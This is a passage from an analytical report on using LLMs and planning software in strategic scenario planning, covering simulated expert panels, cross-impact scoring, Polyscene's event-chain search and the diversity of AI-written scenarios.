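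In *Improving Scenario-Technique by a Semi-Automatized Consistency Assessment Based on Pattern Recognition* (2020), Gräßler, Scholle and Thiele added a neural network. They collected 56 tables in which students had rated 16 factors in the market for services that help people cope with extreme weather. The network sorted the ratings for each pair of factors into one of six patterns, such as two factors rising together or one rising as the other falls. A program then guessed missing patterns, using rules the researchers had drawn from the same tables.

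With a quarter of a table filled in, the program guessed 45% of the missing patterns correctly. Always choosing one of the most common patterns would have been right about 23% of the time, so the rules helped, but most of the guesses were still wrong. Filling in more of the table by hand made little difference. The program also did not yet turn the guessed patterns back into individual scores.

These systems used only the numbers already in the table, so they would have proposed the same values whatever the factors were about. An LLM can consider what each factor means and give a reason for a score. Within months of ChatGPT's release, Policy Horizons Canada's *Three ways ChatGPT could support strategic foresight* (2023) suggested using it in this way, to produce ideas about how factors such as longer lifespans and automation might affect each other.

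### A table filled in by five simulated experts

In their April 2026 study of Germany's energy transition, Ross and Ross set the central question and the rules of discussion, and an LLM did the rest without human intervention. The model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, simulated a panel of five experts, who specialised in policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the European and global context.

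The panel chose 15 factors, including policy stringency, public acceptance and the role of hydrogen, and gave each three states. That makes 14,348,907 combinations and a table of 1,890 scores. At one minute per score, a human panel would need more than 31 hours to fill in the table. The simulated experts had instructions to state their positions, challenge one another and avoid agreeing too quickly, but they had to agree on one answer for every item and explain it. They also rated their confidence in each score from 1 to 5.

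The researchers wanted pathways from 2025 to 2050 rather than a list of end states, so their program ran 10,000 simulations in five-year steps instead of only searching for every consistent combination. In each simulation, it varied the agreed scores at random, with a standard deviation ranging from 0.2 where the panel was most confident to 1.5 where it was least confident. It widened these variations for later years and added random shocks. Most factors then moved to whichever state had the most support. A few, including policy stringency and public acceptance, changed between periods according to probabilities that the panel had set.

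The share of simulations in line with net-zero emissions rose towards 2050. Ross and Ross explain that the panel scored stricter policy, more renewables and better grids as all supporting that outcome. The simulations therefore show what the panel's beliefs imply when combined, but cannot show whether those beliefs are right.

### The simulated stakeholders

The same LLM then played ten stakeholders, including industry, trade unions, households, investors and environmental groups, who had to choose one pathway. The candidates were pathways that had come up often or differed from the rest, excluding those with implausible timelines. The panel narrowed them to four and agreed on criteria such as feasibility, ambition and equity. Each stakeholder weighted the criteria individually, but the panel agreed on a score from 1 to 5 for each pathway on each criterion. A program calculated each pathway's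 weighted total for each stakeholder and ranked the pathways by their average totals. The panel used this ranking in a final discussion.

At first the industry representative wanted to expand the electricity grid rapidly, while the civil society representative cared more about public acceptance and land use. They settled on a pathway that reaches net zero with a limited role for hydrogen, and in which policy and the carbon price tighten only in 2045. The late policy change was a chance result of this simulation. Another panel of three simulated experts turned the pathway into figures for energy models, with ranges and a few alternative pathways.

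The choice is weak evidence of what real stakeholders would prefer. Ross and Ross had told the panel to favour pathways that reach net zero by 2050 and to choose another kind only if it could justify an exception. The simulated stakeholders also shared one set of scores, so in the final calculation they could disagree about what mattered but not about how feasible or fair a pathway was. In real disputes over power lines, people often disagree about feasibility and fairness. The decision also involves values, so a simulated union representative has no authority to make it for union members.

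A city or ministry could still use the exercise to prepare for a meeting with real stakeholders, changing the composition of the panel at almost no cost to see which objections come up. Ross and Ross suggest this use and compare it to a wind tunnel for testing policies.

### What Ross and Ross did not test

Ross and Ross warn that a combination that passes the balance rule may still make a poor story, because its parts can be hard to reconcile in writing. They also acknowledge that the results depend on broad instructions that barely steered the panel, that the figures can jump abruptly from one period to the next, and that their method does not represent a complete break in how the energy system works. They recommend that people check or refine the storyline at selected stages, particularly if it will inform a decision.

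The most important omission is that Ross and Ross did not ask human energy specialists to score the same factors. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how many of the 1,890 scores the specialists would have changed, or whether the changes would have led to different pathways. The 10,000 simulations cannot replace it, because they all start from one panel's scores and rely on that panel's own estimate of its confidence.

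The researchers kept full transcripts of more than 250,000 words. Anyone can look up why the panel chose a particular score, which few human workshops allow, although checking the full record takes a lot of work. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, and Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld also use the scores to illustrate new methods of calculation. Ross warns readers not to confuse judgements of this kind with measured effects, which is sound advice for anyone who uses the table.

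### Whether one model can hold five opinions

If five people independently give the same score, their agreement is some evidence that the score is right. Agreement among five characters played by one model is much weaker evidence, because the characters draw on the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes. In Ross and Ross's workshop, one system also wrote the whole discussion, so there were no separate first answers like those a Delphi study collects.

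Lorenz and Fritz, whose simulated experts differed more between models than between roles, also tested whether the roles mattered. They replaced a panel of five security specialists, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, with five identical "superforecasters". The panel's average estimates changed by 3.0 percentage points with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 with Claude Opus 4.1. Both changes are far smaller than the gap between the two human panels that answered the same questions.

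*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports the same pattern in a different task, labelling texts. One model gave similar answers whichever expert it played, while different models playing the same expert agreed less. The researchers also simulated debates by giving LLMs the labels that two human experts had chosen separately and having them argue towards an agreed answer. The debates reached the answer the human experts had actually agreed on in only about half the cases, and giving the debaters expert roles did not help.

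Expert roles may mainly change how an answer sounds. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared answers to 1,140 questions with and without such roles. The roles made answers seem more expert and better structured but harder to read, and had little effect on overall quality. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), expert roles improved some kinds of writing but lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions in all four subject groups. Choosing a score from -3 to +3 is probably more like answering a multiple-choice question than writing an essay.

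Roles can still be useful as a checklist. A model told to think about public acceptance, grid capacity and labour shortages in turn may mention an influence it would otherwise have left out. But planners should treat the panel's agreed score as one informed opinion. In a footnote, Ross and Ross mention an alternative "council" in which each expert is a different AI model. That would give somewhat more independent answers, although models from different companies learn from much of the same text and can share errors too.

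### How machine-made scores compare with people's

*LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI* (Pehlke and Jansen, 2025) makes one of the closer comparisons with human work. A Swedish research institute had analysed the transport of clothes from Shanghai to Scandinavia by having people list the important factors and score how strongly each influenced the others, from 0 to 3. Pehlke and Jansen had GPT-5 do the same kind of analysis 100 times from a short description of the problem.

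On average, GPT-5's lists covered 55.5% of the 26 factors in the human study. It listed fuel prices in 99 of 100 runs, but covered only 39% of the factors managers had added about the company itself. Part of that gap is due to the instructions, which asked about transport, but the gap is also consistent with insiders knowing things that an outsider does not.

The method then uses the scores to give each factor one of four roles, such as a driver, which affects many others but is hardly affected itself. For the factors on both lists, GPT-5 and the human study assigned the same role 57% of the time, compared with about 25% expected from guessing. Pehlke and Jansen attribute the disagreements to the method, because small differences in scores can change a factor's role, and they expect that two groups of people would also differ. This is plausible, but they could not check it with only one human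 study. GPT-5 had also scored its own list of factors, so the comparison does not test its scoring alone.

An LLM judge gave the machine's analyses an average of 92.97 points out of 100 and the human analysis 93. This is weak evidence that they were equally good, because the judge was itself a version of GPT-5 and graded how well each analysis followed the method, not whether the scores in it were correct.

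An LLM can also give consistent answers that are unreliable. Kandris, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-assisted elicitation of conditional probabilities in causal networks*, compared LLMs' and human experts' estimates of how likely urban greening and rainwater schemes were to have certain effects. The LLMs gave nearly the same answers each time and ranked the risks plausibly, but they disagreed with the experts on individual probabilities, and in some tests the errors carried through to the final results. The researchers regard the LLMs' figures as a workable first draft that needs expert supervision. They also found that open-source models given relevant documents did about as well as commercial ones, which is useful when the documents are confidential.

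Different judgements can lead to the same conclusions. In *The Agentic Leash*, Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026) had LLMs read texts and draw maps of which factors influence which. These maps had different numbers of factors and links from the maps people had drawn, but settled into the same repeating patterns when run as simulations. However, the LLMs had texts to work from, and no text exists on how crowding affects ridership in the bus company's villages.

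The kind of error matters as well. Ganum and Atashbar (2026), in *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, found that GPT models gave higher ratings than human economists, and their ratings varied less. Scoring everything a point too high would be harmless in a cross-impact table, because Weimer-Jehle proves that adding the same number to all the scores for one projection's influence on the projections of another factor leaves the consistent scenarios unchanged. Optimism does harm when it favours some projections over others, for example if a model consistently overstates the support for high ridership or net zero.

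Human scores are not a proven standard either. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods from other industries, found theoretical arguments that cross-impact analysis is accurate but no empirical studies. A good test of an LLM would therefore need at least two human panels. The panels and several LLMs would score the same factors separately, and researchers would compare the individual scores and the resulting scenarios. If the LLMs differed from each panel no more than the panels differed from each other, planners would have little reason to insist on human scores for general subjects. Scores that depend on knowledge of a particular company would need a separate test.

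### Choosing which scores people should check

Until such tests exist, planners can have LLMs draft the table and use people where a mistake would matter most. The bus company could ask three models from different developers to score every influence independently and give a reason for each score. The software would then vary the scores, one at a time and several together, to find which ones change the set of consistent scenarios.

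People would check the scores that alter the scenarios and those on which the models disagree. They would also check a random sample of the rest, in case all three models share an error. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* similarly uses disagreement between models to direct experts' attention when they revise the instructions for labelling texts.

In the small example, the depot manager would need to look at only two of the six scores, the effects of restrictions and of crowding on ridership. The manager remembers passengers returning to their cars after an earlier timetable change, which is relevant to both. If the manager still scores the effect of restrictions at 0 and the models still give +2, the planners can run the calculation with each value instead of averaging them, and show the board both results. In one, restrictions on cars help to keep the buses full. In the other, passengers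 come and go, and buying a large new fleet is much riskier.

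## Generating chains of events with planning software

A consistent combination of projections describes the end state in 2045 but not how it came about. Planning software can generate the missing chain of events. The software comes from automated planning, a branch of AI that finds a series of steps leading from one situation to another, such as the moves a robot needs to sort rings onto pegs. People describe the starting state, what each actor wants and the events that could happen, including the conditions each event requires and how it changes the situation. The program works out which sequences of events are possible.

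Planning software normally looks for a route to a particular goal. Scenario planners, who want to know where events could lead, can drop the goal, limit the number of events and have the program find every outcome within that limit.

### IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor

IBM built an early system of this kind. *IBM Scenario Planning Advisor* (Sohrabi, Katz and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which experts drew maps of causes and effects. On one map, high inflation could weaken a currency, which could eventually lead IBM to reconsider its prices. Experts rated the likelihood and impact of each link as low, medium or high. Users picked current risks from the news, and the program searched for the highest-rated chains connecting these risks to a consequence for IBM. It then grouped similar chains into three to six scenarios.

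One risk expert and an assistant spent three months on the maps, consulting other experts. The IBM teams that tried the system reported that about 80% of its scenarios identified something that affected their business, but they had no earlier process to compare it with.

In *IBM Scenario Planning Advisor*, Feblowitz, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2020) then automated much of the map-making. A small language model searched documents for answers to questions such as "What causes X?", and users could correct the draft map. A client estimated that the new system could produce a map and ten scenarios in about 11 hours, compared with about 3,800 person-hours by hand. In the client's trial, the system found 1,775 causal links in 293 documents (about six per document), while experts found 34 in 22 documents (about 1.5 per document). People may have overlooked the extra links or thought them too trivial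 to record, and the figures do not show how many were correct.

The Advisor searches for highly rated chains, so it favours futures that experts already consider likely or important. Polyscene, a program Abdelwahed and colleagues presented in October 2026, does not rank chains.

### Polyscene's Shell example

The researchers explain Polyscene with a simplified version of Shell's situation in 1972. A cartel of oil producers is united and the region is at peace. The United States imports oil and is an ally of Israel, which has a hostile neighbour, Egypt. Only five events can happen.

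| Event | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| War breaks out | The region is at peace | The region is at war |
| The importer resupplies its ally | The region is at war | The ally has new supplies |
| The cartel imposes an embargo | The importer has resupplied its ally, and the cartel is united | The importer is less able to buy oil |
| The cartel splits | The cartel is united | The cartel is divided |
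| The importer's economy grows | The cartel is divided | The importer is better able to buy oil |

The analyst also states what Shell cares about, which is the importer's ability to buy oil. The scenarios should differ in whether the cartel stays united and whether there is war. Shell expects unity and peace.

With a limit of three events, 14 sequences are possible, including one in which nothing happens. Polyscene applies the usual quality criteria as strict rules. Ten sequences fail because they contain a war or a split that no actor's later action depends on. Two more fail because the importer's ability to buy oil is the same at the end as at the start. In one of the two remaining scenarios, war breaks out, the importer resupplies its ally and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the importer's economy grows.

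Additional rules matter in larger models. Every action must advance its actor's aims, respond to another actor's action, or prepare for a later action that does one of these. The program also rejects contradictory states, such as an embargo by a divided cartel, and returns only one scenario for each outcome.

These rules are cruder than the criteria they stand for. A scenario counts as relevant if something the organisation cares about has changed by the end, and as challenging if its ending is not the expected one. A board could find a scenario dull even though it passes both tests.

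The example also benefits from hindsight. The researchers based its events on the 1973 embargo, whereas Shell's own scenarios were about oil supply and the producers' revenues. Once someone has written down that resupplying an ally allows an embargo, the program will easily find the embargo.

### Wars among six countries

The first full test starts on 1 January 2021 with China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. An outcome is the set of country pairs at war when the scenario ends. Polyscene found ways to reach eight of the 32,768 conceivable outcomes within five events, which took 8.4 seconds on a laptop. Five of the 15 pairs go to war in at least one scenario: Iran with Israel, Ukraine or the United States, and Russia with Ukraine or the United States.

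All three pairs that fought by 1 January 2026 are among those five. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Iran and Israel exchanged strikes in 2024 and fought again in June 2025, when the United States also bombed Iranian nuclear sites. A random choice of five pairs would include all three about 2% of the time (66 of 3,003 possible choices).

Beating chance is an easy test, however, because anyone following the news in 2021 knew that Iran and Israel were enemies. A harder test is to beat Polyscene's own starting data, which class three pairs as hostile (Iran–Israel, Iran–Ukraine and Iran–United States) and four as tense (Russia–Israel, Russia–Ukraine, Russia–United States and China–United States). A planner who listed these seven pairs would also have included all three wars. The search improved on that list slightly by removing Russia–Israel and China–United States, which did not fight.

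The chains of events, which are planning software's main advantage over cross-impact balance, were less accurate than the outcomes. In the scenario that ends with only Iran and the United States at war, Iran strikes first, but in June 2025 the United States did. In the scenario for Russia and Ukraine, Russia masses forces and attacks, as it really did, but the scenario has Ukraine first ask Iran for support and threaten Russia. A company using these scenarios to choose early warning signs would have watched for some of the wrong ones.

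The limit on events also affects which outcomes the program can find. Five events are too few to start both the Russia–Ukraine and the Iran–United States wars, which were under way at the same time in June 2025. With seven events, Polyscene found 11 outcomes, including the one with both wars.

### Blocked shipping routes

The second test was about how trouble on a shipping route could affect a manufacturer's stock of parts. For a European factory whose parts come through the Suez Canal, Polyscene found three outcomes within five events: the canal is closed, container ships take another route, or both. Both happened in March 2021, when the container ship Ever Given blocked the canal for six days. Abdelwahed and colleagues do not count this match as a success, because they had used the same blockage to set their threshold for calling a route closed. From December 2023, container lines avoided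 the Red Sea after attacks on ships. Polyscene's outcomes include this rerouting, but in its scenario the ships divert because of a blockage.

Polyscene missed the consequence that a manufacturer would probably care about most, factory stoppages. Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted European plants in January 2024 because of the diversions. In the model, a factory stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, and that chain is too long for a limit of five. Raising the limit to seven still gave only three outcomes, partly because the model treats a late delivery as a single event however long the delay lasts.

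The Strait of Hormuz shows how much the end date of a test can matter. None of Polyscene's three outcomes for the strait had occurred when the test period ended on 1 January 2026. Eight weeks later, on 28 February, the strait was effectively closed to normal commercial traffic, and it has remained so, according to Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026). In early October, satellite tracking recorded an average of 0.6 tankers a day, compared with 40.4 before the closure, though some ships sail untracked.

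### What people supplied

Abdelwahed and colleagues write that they automate scenario planning, but they also describe their work more narrowly, as automating the narratives while analysts keep control of the model. The narrower description is accurate. For the test with six countries, people supplied:

- the countries, the starting date and the limit of five events
- 65 types of event, with their conditions and effects, based on an existing classification of news events
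- rules about how countries behave, for example that a country attacks another only after one of them has put pressure on the other
- much of the information about the countries' motives, borders, alliances and sanctions
- thresholds for interpreting the news, for example that two countries are at war if each used force against the other at least 280 times in a week
- the concerns (trade partnerships and the six economies) and the drivers (whether each pair is at war)

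A script used a week of news to work out the relations between the countries, and the planning software did the search. People defined the object of investigation, chose the key factors and projections, and wrote the rules for which events can follow others. The software formed the scenarios and produced an outline of events for each, which somebody would still have to turn into a readable story.

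Being able to reuse the model partly makes up for the work of building it. An analyst can apply the same event types to other countries, and can run the model again whenever the news changes, whereas few organisations could repeat a workshop that often.

### The hindsight problem

The researchers published their model in 2026, when they knew which wars had happened. That knowledge can influence the choice of countries and other parts of a model, even if they try to ignore it. In its survey of foreign-policy experts for 2021, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, ranked North Korea's nuclear programme above the previous year's top threat and put a crisis over Taiwan in the top tier for the first time. Polyscene's six countries include neither North Korea nor Taiwan. A clearer example is the port of Baltimore, one of the four routes in the shipping test. Few people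 would have chosen it in January 2021, three years before a ship hit a bridge there and closed the port.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a similar problem in tests of LLMs on past events. People who write the questions afterwards know what happened, so their choice of questions can reveal the answers.

Abdelwahed and colleagues limited the problem by taking the shipping events from sources published before 2021 and setting the thresholds for conflict using news from 2020. But they still had to decide for themselves what the conditions and effects of the shipping events were. They rightly present the comparison with history as an illustration, not as a standalone test.

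### A fair test

A fair test would fix the model before the events it is meant to cover:

1. People who did not build the program choose many groups of countries, because wars are rare and one group would prove little.
2. The researchers publish the model, the limit on events, the end date and the definition of a war.
3. Others draw up competing lists for the same countries, using expert opinion, an LLM, or simply the pairs with the worst relations. All the lists are the same length, since a list of every pair could never miss a war.
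4. When the period ends, independent judges count the wars that each list included and compare Polyscene's chains with what happened.

Expert opinion could be hard to beat. The Council on Foreign Relations asked more than 600 experts about the risks for 2026, and they warned of renewed armed conflict between Iran and Israel. On 28 February, Israeli and American airstrikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, as Elimam and Abouhassira (2026) report in *Tanker traffic slows in Strait of Hormuz after US and Iran clashes*.

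This test would measure only whether a set of scenarios covers what later happens, but a scenario can improve a decision even if it never comes true.

### Whether an LLM could write the event model

LLMs can already write the rules for simple, well-defined worlds. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) gave an LLM agent plain descriptions of tasks, such as moving coloured rings between pegs, and the names of the possible actions. The agent had to work out each action's conditions and effects. Planning software then used these rules to produce working plans for 89.6% of 106 problems. LLMs that planned without writing rules first managed at most 74.5%.

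In *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) had two small language models write the rules for ten standard planning tasks. Planning software solved 95% of the problems with DeepSeek-v4-flash's rules and 93% with GPT-5-mini's. On the hardest task, which involves a robot barman, it solved only 47% and 33%. GPT-5-mini's rules for that task included more than 90% of the correct conditions and effects, so a few mistakes in the rules can make the software fail on most problems.

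The researchers could find these mistakes because each task has a known correct answer, but nobody has a correct list of the conditions under which Iran would attack Israel. A program can also run smoothly with bad rules. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Silveira and Martins, 2026) shows that planning software can solve a problem that an LLM has misdescribed. Testing an LLM's model on past events would bring back the hindsight problem, because the LLM has probably read about those events. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proves that nobody can tell from forecasts and outcomes alone how much such knowledge has raised a score.

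An LLM could still write a useful first draft. For the invented bus company, it might propose 40 events with their conditions and effects, such as the regional government ending its payments for village routes. The planners could then remove one condition at a time and rerun the search to see which conditions change the outcomes, and check those most carefully. They would also have to add what the LLM could not know, such as the chair's promise about the old depot. If the board keeps that promise, the money from selling the depot arrives at least two years late.

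## Writing the scenarios

Writing a scenario turns a consistent combination of outcomes or a chain of events into a story people can picture. LLMs write fluent, detailed stories that readers often rate above those written by ordinary people. But the stories tend to resemble one another, which matters more when planners need a set of scenarios than when they need a single story. Planners can reduce the problem by giving the LLM the outline and local facts before it writes.

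### The parts of a written scenario

Elaboration involves several kinds of work, which the invented bus company can illustrate:

- A causal storyline explains how one event leads to the next. The city charges drivers, so commuters switch to the bus, so the buses fill up.
- Concrete detail gives people something to picture, such as a 7:40 bus that is full by the third stop.
- A point of view shows the future as one person meets it, perhaps a passenger whom the full bus leaves behind.
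- Images and staged experiences let people see the future or act it out. The directors could look at a picture of the queue, or stand in a mock-up of the bus.

The storyline matters most for testing a strategy, because it gives the board causes to watch for and respond to. An LLM can easily write a chain of events, but as Abdelwahed and colleagues point out, it cannot guarantee that the chain works. Their planning software can guarantee this within the rules people give it, but its output does not read as fluent prose. Planners could use the software to produce the sequence and an LLM to write it up. Somebody would then have to check that the story kept every event in order and added none.

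### From raw material to finished stories

Spaniol and Rowland (2023), in *AI-assisted scenario generation for strategic planning*, noted that ChatGPT could produce scenarios on almost any topic at practically no cost. They expected it to provide "raw material" for people to develop, and thought it unlikely to replace scenario writers altogether. They thought the value of the material depended largely on the user's skill in eliciting it.

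The OECD's *Instant Scenarios*, a guide for experienced futurists, has AI write the whole text. Two OECD staff members needed scenarios for strategy meetings and had minutes rather than weeks. They spent about half of that time defining the purpose and listing their organisation's aims, the partners it dealt with and outside factors such as elections. They then gave an AI model seven instructions, correcting each answer before going on:

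1. Study this background information.
2. List the most important objectives for our strategy.
3. List changes among our partners and decision-makers that could disrupt those objectives.
4. List surprising political, economic, technological, social or environmental changes that could do the same.
5. Combine these into four contrasting stories, each with a catchy name.
6. Write two questions that each story raises for us.
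7. Put everything in a table, with opportunities and threats.

The guide's summary of the division of labour, "AI writes for you; it doesn't think for you", only partly matches its instructions. People list the partners and outside factors. In steps 3 to 5, the AI proposes how these might change and combines the changes into stories, and people correct and add to its answers. The OECD considers the results adequate for informal discussion among critical colleagues, but not for official publications without a thorough review.

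Some projects still use AI only at the start. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) describes one in which machine learning found themes in thousands of papers on governing the high seas. The project turned its scenarios into short science-fiction stories in the last step. At Unum, by contrast, an LLM wrote the stories from people's outlines. People supplied the raw material and the LLM developed it, which is nearly the reverse of what Spaniol and Rowland expected.

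### How readers rated AI-written scenarios

Researchers have rarely studied the quality of scenarios written by LLMs. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of scenario methods in computer science, found just two works with such scenarios, both by the same group.

The first, *Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024), had GPT-4 write short stories about harm that generative AI might do through the American news media by 2029. GPT-4 then rewrote each story as if the EU's transparency rules for AI-generated content applied. The researchers dropped the kinds of harm that GPT-4 failed to depict, which left 117 pairs of stories. They had 234 people in the United States rate the pairs from 1 to 5, with six people rating each pair.

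The original stories averaged 3.94 for plausibility, 3.79 for the number of people who could be affected, 3.66 for severity and 3.06 for how far the harm fell specifically on vulnerable groups. The rewritten versions averaged 0.38 points lower for severity and about the same for plausibility.

Members of the public found the stories believable. The study included no stories written by people, so it does not show whether theirs would have been better. It also provides little evidence about whether the rules would work. In one story, a fabricated scandal drives a candidate out of an election. In the rewritten version, the article carries an "AI-generated" label and news readers all pay attention to the fact-checking. The raters were responding to a story GPT-4 wrote on the assumption that people heed labels, and a policymaker would need to question that assumption.

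In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues replaced the raters with a model trained to match such people's scores. An LLM rewrote nine of the GPT-4 stories under many combinations of policies, and a program searched for combinations that balanced lower perceived harm against cost and public support. The researchers stress that perceived harm is not actual harm. They excluded any combination whose story scored below 3 for plausibility, which happened less than 0.1% of the time. Nearly all the stories may have been plausible, but passing a check that almost no story fails is weak evidence that they were.

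Other evidence suggests that LLMs rate scenarios as more plausible than people do. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), workers rated the plausibility of AI-written scenarios about risks in their own jobs at an average of 4.03 out of 5, while an LLM judge rated it at 4.81. The workers rated the scenarios' usefulness at 3.70.

No sound blind comparison of complete scenarios by people and by AI seems to have been published. The closest is a small test of single sentences. In *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4*, Kozachek (2023) reduced scenarios from public reports to about a sentence each and had the three models write similar ones. Forty-two specialists in foresight or AI then judged whether a person or an AI had written each sentence in a sample. They mistook the human sentences for AI writing almost twice as often as they correctly identified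 them as human.

But Kozachek asked experts which sentences seemed human, not which were better, and a single sentence is too short for a storyline. The experts could not identify AI's work from a line or two, even in 2023, but that does not show that a board would learn as much from an AI-written scenario as from a human one.

### What studies of fiction suggest

Studies of short fiction offer only indirect evidence, because a story can entertain readers without giving a board reason to reconsider its plan.

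MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* reports an experiment in which 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. Readers rated ChatGPT's stories higher for quality and engagement. With only three stories of each kind, the result may depend on which ones the researchers chose. Readers also preferred stories they believed a person had written, whether or not a person had. A fair comparison of scenarios must therefore hide who wrote them. The OECD rightly advises planners to disclose their use of AI, but because of this preference, directors may then take the scenarios less seriously.

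*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a larger set of stories. Six contributors worked on each story in turn, planning it, writing it, then reviewing and revising it twice. Readers who did not know the source rated each story's creativity out of 7. Stories made entirely by GPT-4 Turbo scored 5.10, and stories made entirely by people scored 4.35. The human contributors were recruited online, so the model outscored ordinary writers rather than professionals.

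In *If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software* (2025), participants described how someone would use a program they wished for. Like scenario writing, this requires detail and a point of view. Of the 25 descriptions that experts rated best, people had written only four without an LLM's help, but people using an LLM also wrote some of the worst.

These studies are reasonable evidence that LLMs handle concrete detail and point of view well, at least for a general audience. The evidence is weaker for causal storylines, because the readers rated their overall impression instead of checking whether each event followed from the last. Images and staged experiences seem to be untested. The OECD suggests using AI's scenarios in such formats, and Unum made short videos, but it is not known whether people plan better for a future after seeing a picture of it than after reading about it. A picture also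 has to include details the planners never discussed, such as who is in the queue, and viewers may assume these are part of the scenario.

### Why sameness matters more in a set

AI can improve each story while making a collection of stories less varied. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one starting idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without being told who had used AI. Stories by writers who could get up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than stories by those who worked alone. They also scored 9.0% higher for usefulness, which measured how well a story suited its audience and could be developed into a book. The gains were largest for the least creative writers and almost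 zero for the most creative.

However, the stories by people with access to GPT-4's ideas were more alike. The increase was about a tenth of the range of similarity among the unaided stories.

Similar endings don't matter to someone reading a single story, but a board reads its scenarios side by side, and the set is useful only if they differ. If three out of four end with new technology and cooperation solving the problem, the board has tested its plan against essentially the same future three times. An LLM can even undo differences that the planners created earlier. If asked to describe a future with few passengers, it might add an app that wins them all back.

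The problem also extends beyond one organisation. If the bus company, its competitors and the ministry that pays for village routes all use similar models, they may prepare for the same futures and overlook the same dangers.

GPT-4 tended to write scenarios that resembled one another. Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos first asked it for ten stories about harm to people's well-being without specifying the kind of harm. Nine dealt with mental harm and none with physical harm. In Kozachek's experiment, GPT-4 gave nearly the same projection for three time horizons. It predicted that renewable hydrogen would be a "mainstream" energy carrier by 2030, a "vital" one by 2040 and "an integral part" of the energy system by 2050.

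Newer models still have this problem. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four small models for *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asking only for a story. At least one of just 11 words, including "Elias", "keeper" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Planners write far more detailed prompts, so they would probably see less repetition.

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, gave ten AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, the same prompts that amateur writers had answered on Reddit. Human judges read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar plot. When the first story was by a model and the other two were by a person and a different model, the judges picked the other model's story 91% of the time. Automated judging of many more stories gave a similar result.

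Researchers disagree about how severe the problem is. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) criticise a well-known 2025 paper by Jiang and co-authors, which measured sameness by turning answers into numbers and comparing them. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this method gives two answers to the same question a high similarity score even when they express different ideas. They also object that the paper had no human answers for comparison. This criticism applies less to Thennal D K and Hatzel, who compared AI with people and partly relied on human judges. Schaeffer and colleagues still found plenty of repetition. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river.

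### Ways to get different stories

Using several models adds only a little variety. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that stories by different models were less alike than stories by a single model, but they still resembled each other more than they resembled human stories.

Asking for variety is not enough either. In the same study, the researchers showed each model all the earlier AI stories for a prompt and asked for one as different as possible, but this increased variety little overall. Raising the randomness setting also did little for most of the small models they tried it on. Schaeffer and colleagues had somewhat more success with instructions such as asking for an unexpected approach. The best instruction cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas. Planners could also have the model write as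 several characters, although *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) notes that few researchers have measured whether this makes the output more creative.

Stories vary more when the prompt specifies how they should differ. Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos got a wider range of stories from GPT-4 when they stopped naming broad themes and asked for each of 50 specific harms, taken from earlier research in which a varied group of people had written stories about the future. Even so, GPT-4 failed on 11 of the 50. It never produced a usable story about discrimination, and when asked for physical harm it wrote about anxiety and paranoia. Scenario planners already have such a list, because each combination of projections specifies what must be true in its story, but they still need to check that the finished text includes it.

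The best evidence for a remedy comes from Li and colleagues, who had people take over different steps of an otherwise automated writing process. They measured variety as the average difference between stories written from the same prompt, which was 0.19 when AI did everything and 0.53 when people did. When a person wrote only the plan, the stories became more varied and readers still rated them as highly as the fully automated ones. When people revised the stories, variety rose but ratings fell. Having people write the draft or comment on it added much less variety.

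This is partly because the AI contributors mostly reworded and embellished what they received, while people more often cut or transformed it. An unusual outline can therefore survive several rounds of AI writing, but a person who only comments on a conventional draft may not change its plot.

Each plan in the experiment came from a different person, so one planner who outlines all four scenarios may get less variety. Some of the human variety was also useless, since one draft dropped its topic, an AI's first moments of consciousness, and described a young man asleep on a bench. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and a newer one might depart further from its first idea, although Thennal D K and Hatzel's results give little reason to expect this.

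The bus company could ask a driver, the depot manager, a village councillor and the finance director to take one combination each and, before seeing any AI text, write 60 words on how it came about. An LLM would then write up each outline as a story in a separate conversation. Someone who had not seen the outlines could read the four stories and name the main cause of each outcome. If two stories had the same cause, the planners would need a new outline for one of them.

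### The bus company's crowded future

The combination of high car restrictions, high ridership and high crowding passed the consistency test earlier, so the remaining task is to make it useful to the board. The two invented versions below describe this same future, and both assume that the company has as many buses as in 2026, which leaves the board's decision open.

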